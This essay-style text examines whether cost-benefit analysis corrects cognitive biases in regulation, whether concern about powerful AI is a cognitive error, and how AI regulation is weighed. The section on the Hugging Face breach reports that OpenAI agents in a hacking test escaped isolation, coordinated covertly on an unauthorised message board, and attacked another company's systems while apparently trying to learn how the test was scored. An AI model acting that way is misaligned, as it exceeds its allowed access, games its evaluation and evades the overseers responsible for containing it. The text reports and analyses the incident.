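Conditions in the experiments were very different from those in a regulatory agency. The participants were ordinary citizens who had a few minutes, and the survey supplied the quantities they needed. An official would have to estimate the time saved or the deaths prevented, often from poor data. None of the experiments tested the availability heuristic or an actual cascade, which are central to Sunstein's case, although party loyalty has something in common with the social pressure in a cascade, and scope insensitivity resembles the neglect of probability. Researchers could test his case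 more directly by showing people a vivid accident, having some of them do an analysis, and checking whether the accident still influenced their choice.

Nobody appears to have replicated the experiments. Newer research has mostly looked at how officials use evidence, rather than whether doing an analysis makes them less biased. For example, the People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) describes experiments on how 1,713 local policymakers in the United States weigh features of a study when deciding whether to recommend expanding a policy.

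### Cost-benefit analysis as a foreign language

Sunstein has compared cost-benefit analysis to a foreign language. The comparison draws on experiments by the psychologists Boaz Keysar, Sayuri Hayakawa and Sun Gyu An (2012), who gave people the disease problem in either their native language or one they had learned later. Only those who used their native language showed the usual framing effect. A foreign language may stir less emotion or make people think more slowly. Sunstein suggests that translating a hazard into numbers and money gives officials a similar distance from their intuitions.

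The analogy with a foreign language helps explain how a badly done analysis could still reduce party loyalty, since even clumsy translation takes effort and attention. It explains the framing results less well. Using a foreign language removed the framing effect in the disease problem, but when Chen and Libgober used a version of the same problem, the analysis alone barely changed the effect. And if the benefit depends on unfamiliarity, it should fade for economists who work with costs and benefits every day.

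Judgments made at a distance from intuition can also be inaccurate. A person who makes the same choice whether the problem mentions lives saved or deaths is consistent, but could still be wrong about how dangerous the disease is. The analogy is a reasonable guess about how the procedure might work, but adds no evidence that it does.

### Officials have the same biases

The cognitive argument works only if officials, or at least their analysts, do better than the public. Viscusi and Gayer dispute this in *Behavioral Public Choice* (2015), arguing that government policy often builds in people's biases instead of overcoming them. Officials have less reason than a private citizen to correct a mistake, because someone else usually bears the consequences. They cite a review which found that, among behavioural economics articles that recommended protecting people from their own errors, 95.5% did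 not analyse whether policymakers could think any better.

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. They borrowed the skin cream test that Kahan and colleagues had used, but replaced gun laws with the minimum wage. Of the staff who saw results for the cream, 65% interpreted them correctly. Only 45%, a lower share than guessing would produce, did so when the same numbers described what happened to poor people's incomes after a rise in the minimum wage.

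Staff were more likely to misread data that conflicted with their political views. Those who strongly favoured equal incomes were about 6 points less likely than neutral colleagues to read the data correctly when it showed that a higher minimum wage had made poor people poorer. Those who strongly favoured larger income differences were about 7 points less likely to read it correctly when it showed that the policy had worked. People with economics degrees made fewer mistakes overall, but their accuracy fell about as much as other people's when the subject was political.

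Banuri and colleagues also gave the staff the disease problem, and 22% chose the gamble when it described lives saved, compared with 65% when it described deaths. That 43-point difference is larger than the one Chen and Libgober found among citizens, although the wording was slightly different. Other evidence also suggests that experience gives limited protection. Chen and Libgober cite Joshua Kertzer's review of experiments on both political elites and ordinary people. Only 12% of the experiments found a difference in the size of the effect between the two groups.

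Cost-benefit analysis may still help officials, but it has to correct for the biases of the people who carry it out. Banuri and colleagues consider it unclear how well safeguards against these biases work. They say policy professionals are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and hiding doubtful assumptions in footnotes.

### A partial test on officials

Toma and Bell (2022) ran the closest test on officials, reported in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*. They asked 191 US federal employees to read about imaginary government programmes and give the highest price at which each would be worth funding. They varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved its final aim or only a step towards it. They then combined these three factors into one measure of impact.

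Elasticity measures how closely the officials' valuations followed a programme's impact. With an elasticity of 1, they would have valued a programme with 100 times the impact 100 times as highly. Their elasticity was 0.33, so they valued such a programme only about 5 times as highly.

Two simple aids helped. One calculated the yearly cost per person who benefited, using figures the officials already had. The other showed a stronger and a weaker version of the same programme on one screen.

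| How officials saw the programmes | Elasticity | Value of a programme with 100 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.33 | About 5 times as high |
| With the cost per person worked out | 0.53 | About 11 times as high |
| Side by side | 0.59 | About 15 times as high |

An official may have good reasons to value qualities of a programme besides its impact, such as its fairness. But the aids added no new facts about impact, so the original answers can't have been settled preferences. The result supports Sunstein's claim about isolation, the error of judging one problem at a time. It also supports the earlier steps of cost-benefit analysis more than pricing, because neither aid put a money value on a health or education outcome.

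The officials who responded may not be typical. Toma and Bell invited 1,469 people, and 13% completed the survey. Many had come through agencies' evidence teams or workshops on analysis, so the average official might be even less sensitive to impact. The cost-per-person figure may also have influenced people partly because it was a number, as the experiments on quantification fixation would predict. If so, officials would follow the chosen measure more closely even if it left out something important.

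### When scrutiny reduces bias

OIRA reviews agencies' cost-benefit analyses, courts may examine them, and opponents search them for mistakes. This should encourage care, but scrutiny can also make judgement worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments on people who expected to explain their judgements to an audience. They tended to think more self-critically if they learned about the scrutiny before forming an opinion and didn't know what the audience wanted to hear. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy and asked how they had reached their judgement.

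People who must justify a judgment often adopt their audience's opinion if they know it. If they have already committed to a choice, they look for arguments to defend it. Scrutiny may have no effect when people lack a better method, such as a statistical one, because trying harder doesn't teach it to them. It can increase bias when the worse choice is easier to justify. In some experiments, people who had to explain a prediction paid more attention to irrelevant details, apparently because ignoring information is hard to defend.

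Cost-benefit analysis meets some of these conditions. It supplies a method, and OIRA's economists are well informed and ask how an agency reached its figures. But an agency usually knows what the White House wants and may have promised the rule before the analysis began. In Chen's mathematical model of the exchange between agencies and OIRA (*Essays on the Cost-Benefit Administrative State*, 2017), an agency's reports become less informative as its aims move further from the president's. Review is therefore most likely to improve an agency's thinking if it starts early and the reviewers haven't already chosen an answer.

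### Predictions and results

Another way to judge the procedure is to compare analysts' predictions with what happened. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson did this for 28 regulations in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). The predicted total cost was too high for 14 and too low for only three. This supports the common complaint that agencies exaggerate the cost of regulation.

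For rules from EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, estimates of the cost per unit of pollution control were often accurate, and the errors went in both directions. Estimates of total cost were too high partly because companies cut pollution less than expected. If an agency predicts that 100 factories will each install a $1 million filter but only 70 do, the rule costs $70 million instead of $100 million, but it also prevents about 30% less harm. The agency overestimated both costs and benefits, so its comparison of the two may still be about right. For rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, however, analysts consistently overestimated the unit cost, partly because companies found cheaper methods than expected.

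Forecasts for public projects tend to err in the opposite direction. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Flyvbjerg and Bester examined 2,062 public investments and found that forecasts understated costs and overstated benefits. On average, rail projects cost about 40% more than forecast and delivered about a third less benefit. A railway forecast to cost $1 billion and deliver $1.5 billion in benefits looks worthwhile, but with errors of that size it would cost $1.4 billion and deliver about $1 billion.

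People who want to build a railway have a reason to be optimistic, and companies that will have to buy filters have a reason to give the agency high cost estimates. But even with honest forecasters, some projects would fall short of their forecasts, because a government that compares twenty projects and builds those with the best forecasts will tend to pick the ones whose forecasts happen to be too favourable.

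Because the errors run in different directions, no single correction would make every analysis more accurate. A transport department could raise its cost estimates by the average overrun on similar projects, as Bent Flyvbjerg has long recommended, but an environmental agency that raised its estimates of total cost would probably make them less accurate. These records also don't show whether analysis is better than no analysis, because officials who decide without an analysis still make predictions but don't write them down.

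### The price of carbon

Some of the most important numbers in a cost-benefit analysis cannot be checked within a few years. One is the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American agencies use it to value rules that reduce emissions, and the official figure has changed with the government. Suppose a rule costs $500 million and its only benefit is preventing 10 million tonnes of emissions. Its benefits exceed its costs only if the social cost of carbon is above $50 per tonne.

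| Official figure | Harm per tonne | Benefit of the rule | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | About $1 to $7 | $10 million to $70 million | No |
| Biden administration, 2021 | $51 | $510 million | Barely |
| EPA, 2023 | $190 | $1.9 billion | Easily |

In 2025 the second Trump administration told agencies to stop pricing greenhouse gas emissions unless the law required it, so an analysis of the same rule today might not put a dollar value on the benefit.

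These figures changed far more than climate science did. The first Trump administration counted only harm inside the United States, whereas the Biden administration counted harm worldwide. They also used different discount rates. At 7% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $1.15 today, compared with $52 at 3% and $138 at 2%. EPA's 2023 figure used a central rate of 2% and newer research on the damage from warming.

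Whether to count harm to foreigners is a question of values, and the choice of discount rate is partly one too. Governments can reasonably disagree about both. But the range makes it hard to treat the final figure as a correction of anyone's bias, because an administration can usually guess which choice will favour its policy. Participants in the highway experiment could have cheated in a similar way, by claiming that an hour saved was worth more when their own party proposed the bill, but party loyalty still fell. Officials, however, have much more at stake and have experts to help them defend a convenient assumption.

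### Alternatives

Sunstein's fourth premise requires cost-benefit analysis to do better than the alternatives, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does. Giving reasons is the only alternative that researchers have compared with cost-benefit analysis in a controlled experiment. It worked at least as well against scope insensitivity, and it is far cheaper than a full analysis, which can cost millions of dollars. Its main weakness is party loyalty, because almost anyone can think of a respectable reason to support their own side, and practice may make this easier. Chen and Libgober cite an experiment by Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan in which asking politicians to justify their judgements made them more biased.

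The quality of a full analysis also depends on the people available to do it. Brookings (2026) notes that the Trump administration has extended the requirement to more agencies, while cuts to staff, data and budgets may make good analysis harder to produce. An agency with two economists and thirty rules might do better to give careful reasons and a short table of effects for most rules, and save full analyses for those with the highest stakes.

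Expert panels bring in knowledge that an agency may lack, but discussion helps with only some problems. In a follow-up experiment, Banuri and colleagues had 78 development economists answer questions alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the minimum wage question improved by 12%, though some of that may have come from seeing the question twice. The framing effect didn't shrink. Banuri and colleagues think discussion helps when one person can point out an answer that the other immediately recognises as right. Few questions about a new hazard have answers that are so easy to recognise.

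Retrospective review checks an existing rule against its results. It is the only one of these methods that can reveal that companies ignored a rule or found a cheaper way to comply. But it comes too late to prevent the first mistake. Officials reviewing their own rule have also already committed to it, and scrutiny tends to make people defensive once they have committed. An outside reviewer would avoid that problem but would still need to know what the agency had expected. A published analysis provides that record, so the two methods work better together than alone. The agency could make the review easier by stating in advance how many companies it expects to comply, what it expects each to spend, and when someone should check.

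## Whether concern about powerful AI is a cognitive error

In the experiments on party loyalty and framing, researchers knew the direction of the bias. Nobody has settled it for concern about powerful AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them. One camp thinks panic has spread among the public and officials should discount the public's fears. The other thinks people worry too little because they can't easily imagine a catastrophe that has never happened. Both draw on the psychology behind Sunstein's first premise, and each accuses the other of errors on his list.

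### AI alarm as a panic

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. He called the fear of AI a "moral panic" and a "social contagion", like earlier scares over electric lighting, cars and radio. He divided people who demand rules into "Baptists", who sincerely fear AI, and "bootleggers", who profit from restrictions, as smugglers did under Prohibition. He counted people paid to research AI risk among the bootleggers.

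Others made similar diagnoses. *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes a cycle in which alarm about an invention rises, fades and moves on to the next one. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley preferred the word "technopanic" in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024). Their history includes the worldwide discussion after a Google engineer claimed in 2022 that a chatbot resembled an eight-year-old.

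In *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen calls Kuran and Sunstein's paper the most important he has come across in twenty years, and he sees cascades in news, politics, activism and the marketing of start-ups. He doesn't mention AI there, though a contagion that spreads fear of a new technology is much the same thing as a cascade. But he writes that nobody can judge how important a topic is from whether there is a cascade or how large it is. In the a16z essay, he grants that a panic may inflate a legitimate concern.

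So Andreessen needs arguments about AI itself, and he offers two. He says that AI has no goals of its own because it did not evolve through a struggle for survival, and that the people who fear it never say what evidence would prove them wrong. Neither argument depends on psychology, and events in 2026 bear on both.

### A resignation that 100 million people saw

The strongest evidence for a cascade is the reaction to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in September 2026. He wrote on X that AI companies were gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had been saying much the same for years.

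| Resignation | Date | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 100 million |

Lichtenberg uses Kuran and Sunstein's theory of cascades to explain why Coxon's warning reached a larger audience than Sharma's. When several warnings are similar, something as arbitrary as who first reposts one can decide which spreads widely. He adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience does not by itself make him more credible than Sharma.

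According to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale e quelli che la vogliono frenare* (2026), Coxon wrote the post with a friend, asked about ten people to share it, including the founder of an advocacy group, and told CNN that they had tried to make it "a bit viral". Within hours, 22 American governors and members of Congress had quoted the post. Lichtenberg calls the political response bipartisan, but by Il Tempo's count 19 of the 22 were Democrats. Coxon fits the description of an availability entrepreneur, though Kuran and Sunstein did not think such people had to be wrong or insincere.

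The view counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of those 100 million people probably dismissed what they saw. Since Leike's resignation, Americans had also turned against data centres, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers two months before this warning. The warning may have spread partly because of the break-in, as one would expect if people were responding to evidence.

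The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI #189* (2026), instead calls the run of resignations and public statements a "preference cascade". Unlike people in a reputational cascade, who profess a worry they don't feel, people in a preference cascade have felt the worry all along and hidden it, and each person who speaks makes it safer for the next. After Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said he put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. If he had long thought so, his statement is honest evidence of what an insider believes, and the earlier silence was misleading.

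These readings differ in what they imply about private opinion, which is why Kuran and Sunstein wanted governments to publish anonymous polls alongside ordinary ones. If private worry rose only after the public statements, the statements probably caused it, but if it was already high, they revealed it. An anonymous survey from late 2025, discussed below, found considerable worry among AI experts well before Coxon resigned. This favours the view that the statements revealed existing worry among experts, but it is little evidence about the people who shared his post.

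### Catastrophes that nobody remembers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, reached the opposite conclusion in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). He argued that the availability heuristic makes people underestimate the danger of human extinction, because nobody can remember one happening. He cited research on floods. Dams prevent the small, frequent ones, so people feel safe and build on the flood plain. When a flood finally gets past the dam, it does so much more damage that average yearly losses can rise. If he is right, a company that quickly fixes every small failure of its AI might also remove the reminders that keep people cautious.

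Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, developed the idea in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). He argues that people neglect rare catastrophes because such events don't come easily to mind, because very large death tolls numb them, and because the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a disaster that would leave no one to sue or to pay. Societies usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it a few times. They can't learn this way from a danger that would destroy them, and Wiener thinks this is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is.

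The public is often more worried than experts about familiar hazards, as in EPA's rankings, but Wiener also expects experts to be more worried than the public about rare catastrophes. AI doesn't fit this pattern neatly. The Pew Research Center reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of the experts it surveyed. But the question covered everything from chatbots to job losses, and the experts earned their living from AI. A fair test of Wiener's claim would require asking both groups only about catastrophe.

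Coxon had trouble picturing the disaster he feared. Asked on a *New York Times* podcast how AI could wipe out humanity, he admitted that a concrete scenario was "a tough question" and suggested that a future Claude might hack a military drone. Zuckerman (2026), in *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)*, found Coxon's difficulty striking because a plausible AI dystopia of surveillance and failing journalism is easy to describe. A sceptic can reasonably count this difficulty against Coxon, but Yudkowsky would predict it whether or not Coxon was right, since a danger without precedent is hard to illustrate.

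### Errors that run both ways

Availability can inflate concern as well as suppress it. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) note in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate the danger of AI, while someone who has watched a cheerful film about AI may underestimate it. Repeated headlines about extinction can also make it seem likely, and a company's repeated advertisements that its products are thoroughly tested can make them seem safe, whatever the evidence. *Gândirea apocaliptică*, in which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed a *New York Times* essay, describes fear of AI as coming ready-made from science fiction.

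A subtler mistake is to judge a story more likely because it is detailed. In a 1982 experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break than the other gave to a break for any reason. The first cannot be more likely, because it is only one way for the second to happen, but the invasion made the break easier to imagine.

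Suppose a scenario for an AI catastrophe has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The whole scenario has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%, though every step sounds likely. A vivid scenario can therefore raise concern too far. But suppose there are 20 separate routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance and independent of the rest. Then

probability of at least one = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

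A person who rejects each route as far-fetched and concludes that there is nothing to worry about makes the opposite mistake. Both sets of figures are invented, and nobody knows how many real routes there are.

Probability neglect is harder to diagnose when nobody knows the probability. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for putting percentages on extinction without any real basis. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, adds that most of these researchers know very little about the fields in which they expect the disaster to begin. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but finds Coxon's account of the companies plausible. Ignoring probability can also mean rounding a small chance down to zero, which is tempting when the outcome is too unpleasant to think about.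 People who barely respond to five times as many jobs may also not feel that eight billion deaths are much worse than eight million.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* (2023), Andreessen says he can tell that the critics are panicking because they never make the positive case. This is Sunstein's complaint about off-screen benefits, and it has some force, since a person who thinks only of rogue agents may forget about faster medical research. But the inverse relation that Alhakami and Slovic found between perceived risk and perceived benefit applies to enthusiasts as well. Andreessen expects AI to make almost everything people care about better, and he also dismisses the idea that it could choose to kill anyone. Both beliefs could be correct, but they are also what one would expect if he likes AI and lets that feeling determine his view of both its benefits and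 its risks.

People who judge one problem at a time might also neglect AI's present harms while they think about extinction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warned that a focus on human extinction may prevent society from addressing the damage AI already does. This claim has been tested directly, unlike most claims in this debate.

### Careers, money and the race

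Within AI companies the most obvious pressure is towards complacency. Employees hope their shares will rise and don't want to believe their own work endangers people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also point to competition: a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost alone, while everyone benefits. A manager in that position has a strong reason to find the risk acceptable. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn of 2026, and whatever the reason, their colleagues might well become more careful about what they say.

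Other pressures encourage alarm. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is, and strict rules might keep smaller rivals out. In some circles, people who take extinction seriously win respect and research grants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic received early investment from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the main donors to the AI safety movement. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

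The accusers have interests too. Sacks recently launched his own political fund to influence AI policy. AI is central to many of the start-ups Andreessen invests in, as Fortune (2023) noted when his essay appeared. His firm had spent $115 million on the 2026 midterm elections, more than anyone else at that point, to promote AI, cryptocurrency and other causes that founders favour, according to a *New York Times* report cited on the podcast Future Around & Find Out.

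A person's interest matters because it affects what they would say if the facts were different. An investor in AI would probably call it safe whether or not it was, so that claim is weak evidence. Statements against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he wrote that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, which reflects badly on his employer. But he leads a team that exists because people take the danger seriously, so his interests are mixed.

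Critics often ask why people who fear AI go on building it. Andreessen argues in the a16z essay that they want credit for the importance of their work, and that observers should watch what they do and ignore what they say. Competition could also explain it, since a developer who believes that rivals will build the same system anyway can be frightened and still carry on. Because both explanations fit, the fact that developers keep building AI can't show whether their fear is sincere.

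### What the studies found

Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman applied the social amplification framework to AI in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2020). They studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 and found that people who linked AI with risk mostly had existential risk in mind, an association that became popular from late 2014. It spread because well-known experts had issued warnings, whereas the alarm over Love Canal and Three Mile Island followed an actual event. This gives some support to the view that talk alone produced the alarm about AI. But when a hazard has not yet done any damage, warnings have to come from experts. Chemists gave the early warnings about CFCs years before anyone saw a hole in the ozone layer.

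In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms, and found evidence against it. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, who read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about the immediate problems. The experiments measured concern just after people read a few headlines, so they can't rule out that years of attention to extinction would draw away research money or legislative time, which are more limited than people's capacity for concern.

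The largest recent study of expert opinion is by Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030.

| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
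|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at hacking | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

For 18 of the 24 risks, the estimated chance of a catastrophe without new safeguards was at least 10%, but "catastrophe" had a broad meaning. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed in 2005), and severe harm to something like democracy. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A newspaper that reported a one-in-five chance of an AI apocalypse would overstate those estimates by a factor of more than 50.

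Combining the figures as if the risks were independent would also be a mistake. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and often share causes. For example, an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could belong under both of the first two headings in the table.

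The study's anonymity protected experts who disagreed with their colleagues, which weakened reputational cascades, but informational cascades were still possible because participants saw each other's answers before revising their own. Participants also rated only the risks in their own field, and people may choose to study a danger because they already think it serious. When they could choose their top concerns from all 24 risks, they put overreliance on AI eighth, though the specialists' ratings placed it twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues think salience may be part of the reason for the difference. They describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

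Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and stood at 50% in 2025. Lichtenberg reports that three pollsters found a majority turning against data centres in February and March 2026, months before the break-in at Hugging Face. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disapproved of building data centres rapidly, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices.

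The breach can't explain a shift that came before it. These questions also don't measure fear of losing control of AI, because a person can oppose a data centre solely because of her electricity bill. The answers do suggest that Coxon was addressing people who already disliked the industry, and Lichtenberg thinks such an audience makes a cascade easier to start.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated when some of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had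 joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Both sides can reconcile this incident with their views. Someone who thinks the alarm is a panic can say that the agents were in a hacking test when they hacked something, that nobody died, and that people discovered the attack and intervened. Someone who is worried can reply that nobody had asked for this attack, that hundreds of agents cooperated in it, and that the developer did not recognise its own agents' work for a week.

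When Stratechery asked Andreessen in the 2023 interview what would change his mind, he replied by asking whether AI systems were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of the earth. They still aren't declaring themselves emperor, but the breach, in which software got out of its test environment and took over someone else's machines, is much closer to seizing control than anything he could have pointed to at the time. It also weakens his claim that the worry yields no testable predictions, because people who feared a loss of control had long predicted that capable agents would get around their restrictions to achieve a narrow goal.

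How far should such an event change a person's mind? Suppose she gives a 10% probability to the worry that developers will one day lose control of an AI system with disastrous results. Suppose also that a breach like this is three times as likely if the worry is right as if it is wrong. All these numbers are illustrative. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three:

odds before the breach = 10% ÷ 90% = 1 to 9

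odds after the breach = 3 × (1 to 9) = 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%.

This is a large change, but she still thinks the worry is probably wrong. Now suppose she reads five reports of the breach and treats each as separate evidence. She multiplies the odds by three five times, or by 243, which gives odds of 27 to 1 and a probability of 96%. Counting the same breach five times is an easy mistake to make. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* (2026), lists METR's investigation, a forensic report from another research group and METR's testimony to the Senate, and Hugging Face and OpenAI had published their own accounts.

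| How she treats the news | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 10% |
| One event, weak evidence | 1.5 | 14% |
| One event | 3 | 25% |
| One event, plus worrying details from later reports | 4.5 | 33% |
| Five independent events | 243 | 96% |

The fourth row is there because later reports can still add information. METR's finding that hundreds of agents cooperated was news to someone who had read only that a breach had occurred. A similar breach at a different company would be stronger evidence than another report about the same breach, though not fully independent if both companies trained their agents in similar ways.

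Years without such a breach should also change her estimate. Suppose the factor of three comes from a 60% chance of a breach in a given year if the worry is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. A year without one is then half as likely if the worry is right (40% against 80%), so her estimate should fall from 10% to about 5%. A person who counts every incident as confirmation but ignores calm years will become more alarmed whatever happens, and someone who explains away every incident makes the opposite error.

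Most honest disagreement is about the factor of three. A sceptic who believes that any agent pushed to score well on a hacking test would behave like this, and that the behaviour has little to do with future disasters, should use a number close to 1. The breach is much stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that AI companies could not reliably contain their own agents in 2026. Someone who gave that claim a 30% probability beforehand, and thought the breach was 20 times more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, should now be about 90% sure of it. People who argue over whether the breach "proves" the danger are often talking about different claims.

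### What a diagnosis of bias can show

The worked model of a cascade showed that people who copy a belief add no evidence for or against it. Suppose a man raised his estimate of the danger from 10% to 25% only because many people seemed worried, and then learns that nearly all of them were repeating Coxon. He should lower his estimate towards 10%, not to zero, and adjust it for whatever Coxon knew. The same applies to a man who stopped worrying because everyone in his office laughed at the idea.

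Yudkowsky, who wrote a chapter on biases, warned against using them to attack opponents. Someone who knows a little psychology is tempted to analyse the people in a dispute instead of learning the subject, and can match almost any unwelcome belief to some bias. He thought a critic should look for factual errors first, and that if there were none, the psychology hardly mattered. Andreessen's best arguments also concern facts, such as whether AI systems can have goals, and their merit does not depend on whether anyone has panicked.

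When the facts are hard to check, diagnosing cognitive errors is more useful for deciding whom to trust, but only if one side is clearly less prone to them. Here neither is. Investors and safety researchers both have money and careers at stake, and both spend their days among people who agree with them. Investors like to cite past panics that came to nothing, while safety researchers like to cite warnings that people ignored. An official who dismissed the worried experts as a cult would have to explain why the confident ones, many of whom own shares in AI companies, were any less biased. She would learn more by asking each side what it expects AI agents to do in the next two years and recording the answers.

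## Weighing the costs and benefits of regulating powerful AI

An official who can't tell which side of the AI debate is more biased still has to decide whether a particular rule is worth its cost. Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to help, but governments can make many of their most important decisions about AI without being required to do one. The best-known official estimate put a monetary figure on the costs of the rules but described the benefits only in words. Outside analysts have tried to improve on this. Some conclude that governments should spend hundreds of billions of dollars on preventing catastrophes, while others think the probabilities behind such figures are worthless.

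### Which measures face the test

In the United States, the cost-benefit requirement applies to rules from federal agencies, including, under 2025 OMB guidance, the historically independent ones. It does not bind Congress. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill would cost the government and businesses, but nobody has to weigh that cost against the benefits. State legislatures, which write much of American AI law, face no federal requirement either. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that there is still no comprehensive federal AI law, while state legislators had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July 2026.

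Voluntary agreements do not require cost-benefit analysis either. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to have an internal team check those controls, and to accept outside audits. No agency issued a rule, so nobody had to estimate what the audits would cost or how much harm they would prevent.

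In August 2026, the White House also finalised a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the scheme a de facto licensing system. If so, companies may in practice need government approval for a new model, under terms whose costs and benefits outsiders cannot check.

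Congress may act next. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and that voters wanted action on AI, though what form that action would take is unclear. A new statute would not have to pass a cost-benefit test, but it might order an agency to write rules that would have to pass one.

The cost-benefit test has weakened even for agencies. In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) note that Clinton's 1993 order still stands, but that a January 2025 order requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to save more from the repeals than the new rule costs. They argue that agencies now effectively compare a rule's costs with savings instead of benefits. An AI safety rule that cost $1 billion a year would need more than $1 billion of savings from repeals, whether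 it prevented $2 billion of harm or $200 billion.

A president could reverse that order, but the analysis would still not cover a decision not to regulate. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that OIRA reviews the rules agencies choose to propose. If no agency proposes a rule on AI, nobody analyses the choice to do nothing. Livermore thinks this matters less for air pollution, where EPA has clear legal duties and long experience, than for catastrophic risks, which inaction is more likely to worsen.

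Livermore wants OIRA to search the whole government for worthwhile measures against catastrophe, including research funding and new laws. There is precedent for this, since under George W. Bush OIRA sent agencies "prompt letters" about worthwhile rules they had not proposed. Sunstein hoped cost-benefit analysis would expose neglected dangers, and such a search would help it do so. But OIRA is short of staff, as Livermore admits, and it answers to a president who may not welcome what it finds.

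### The 2020 guidance

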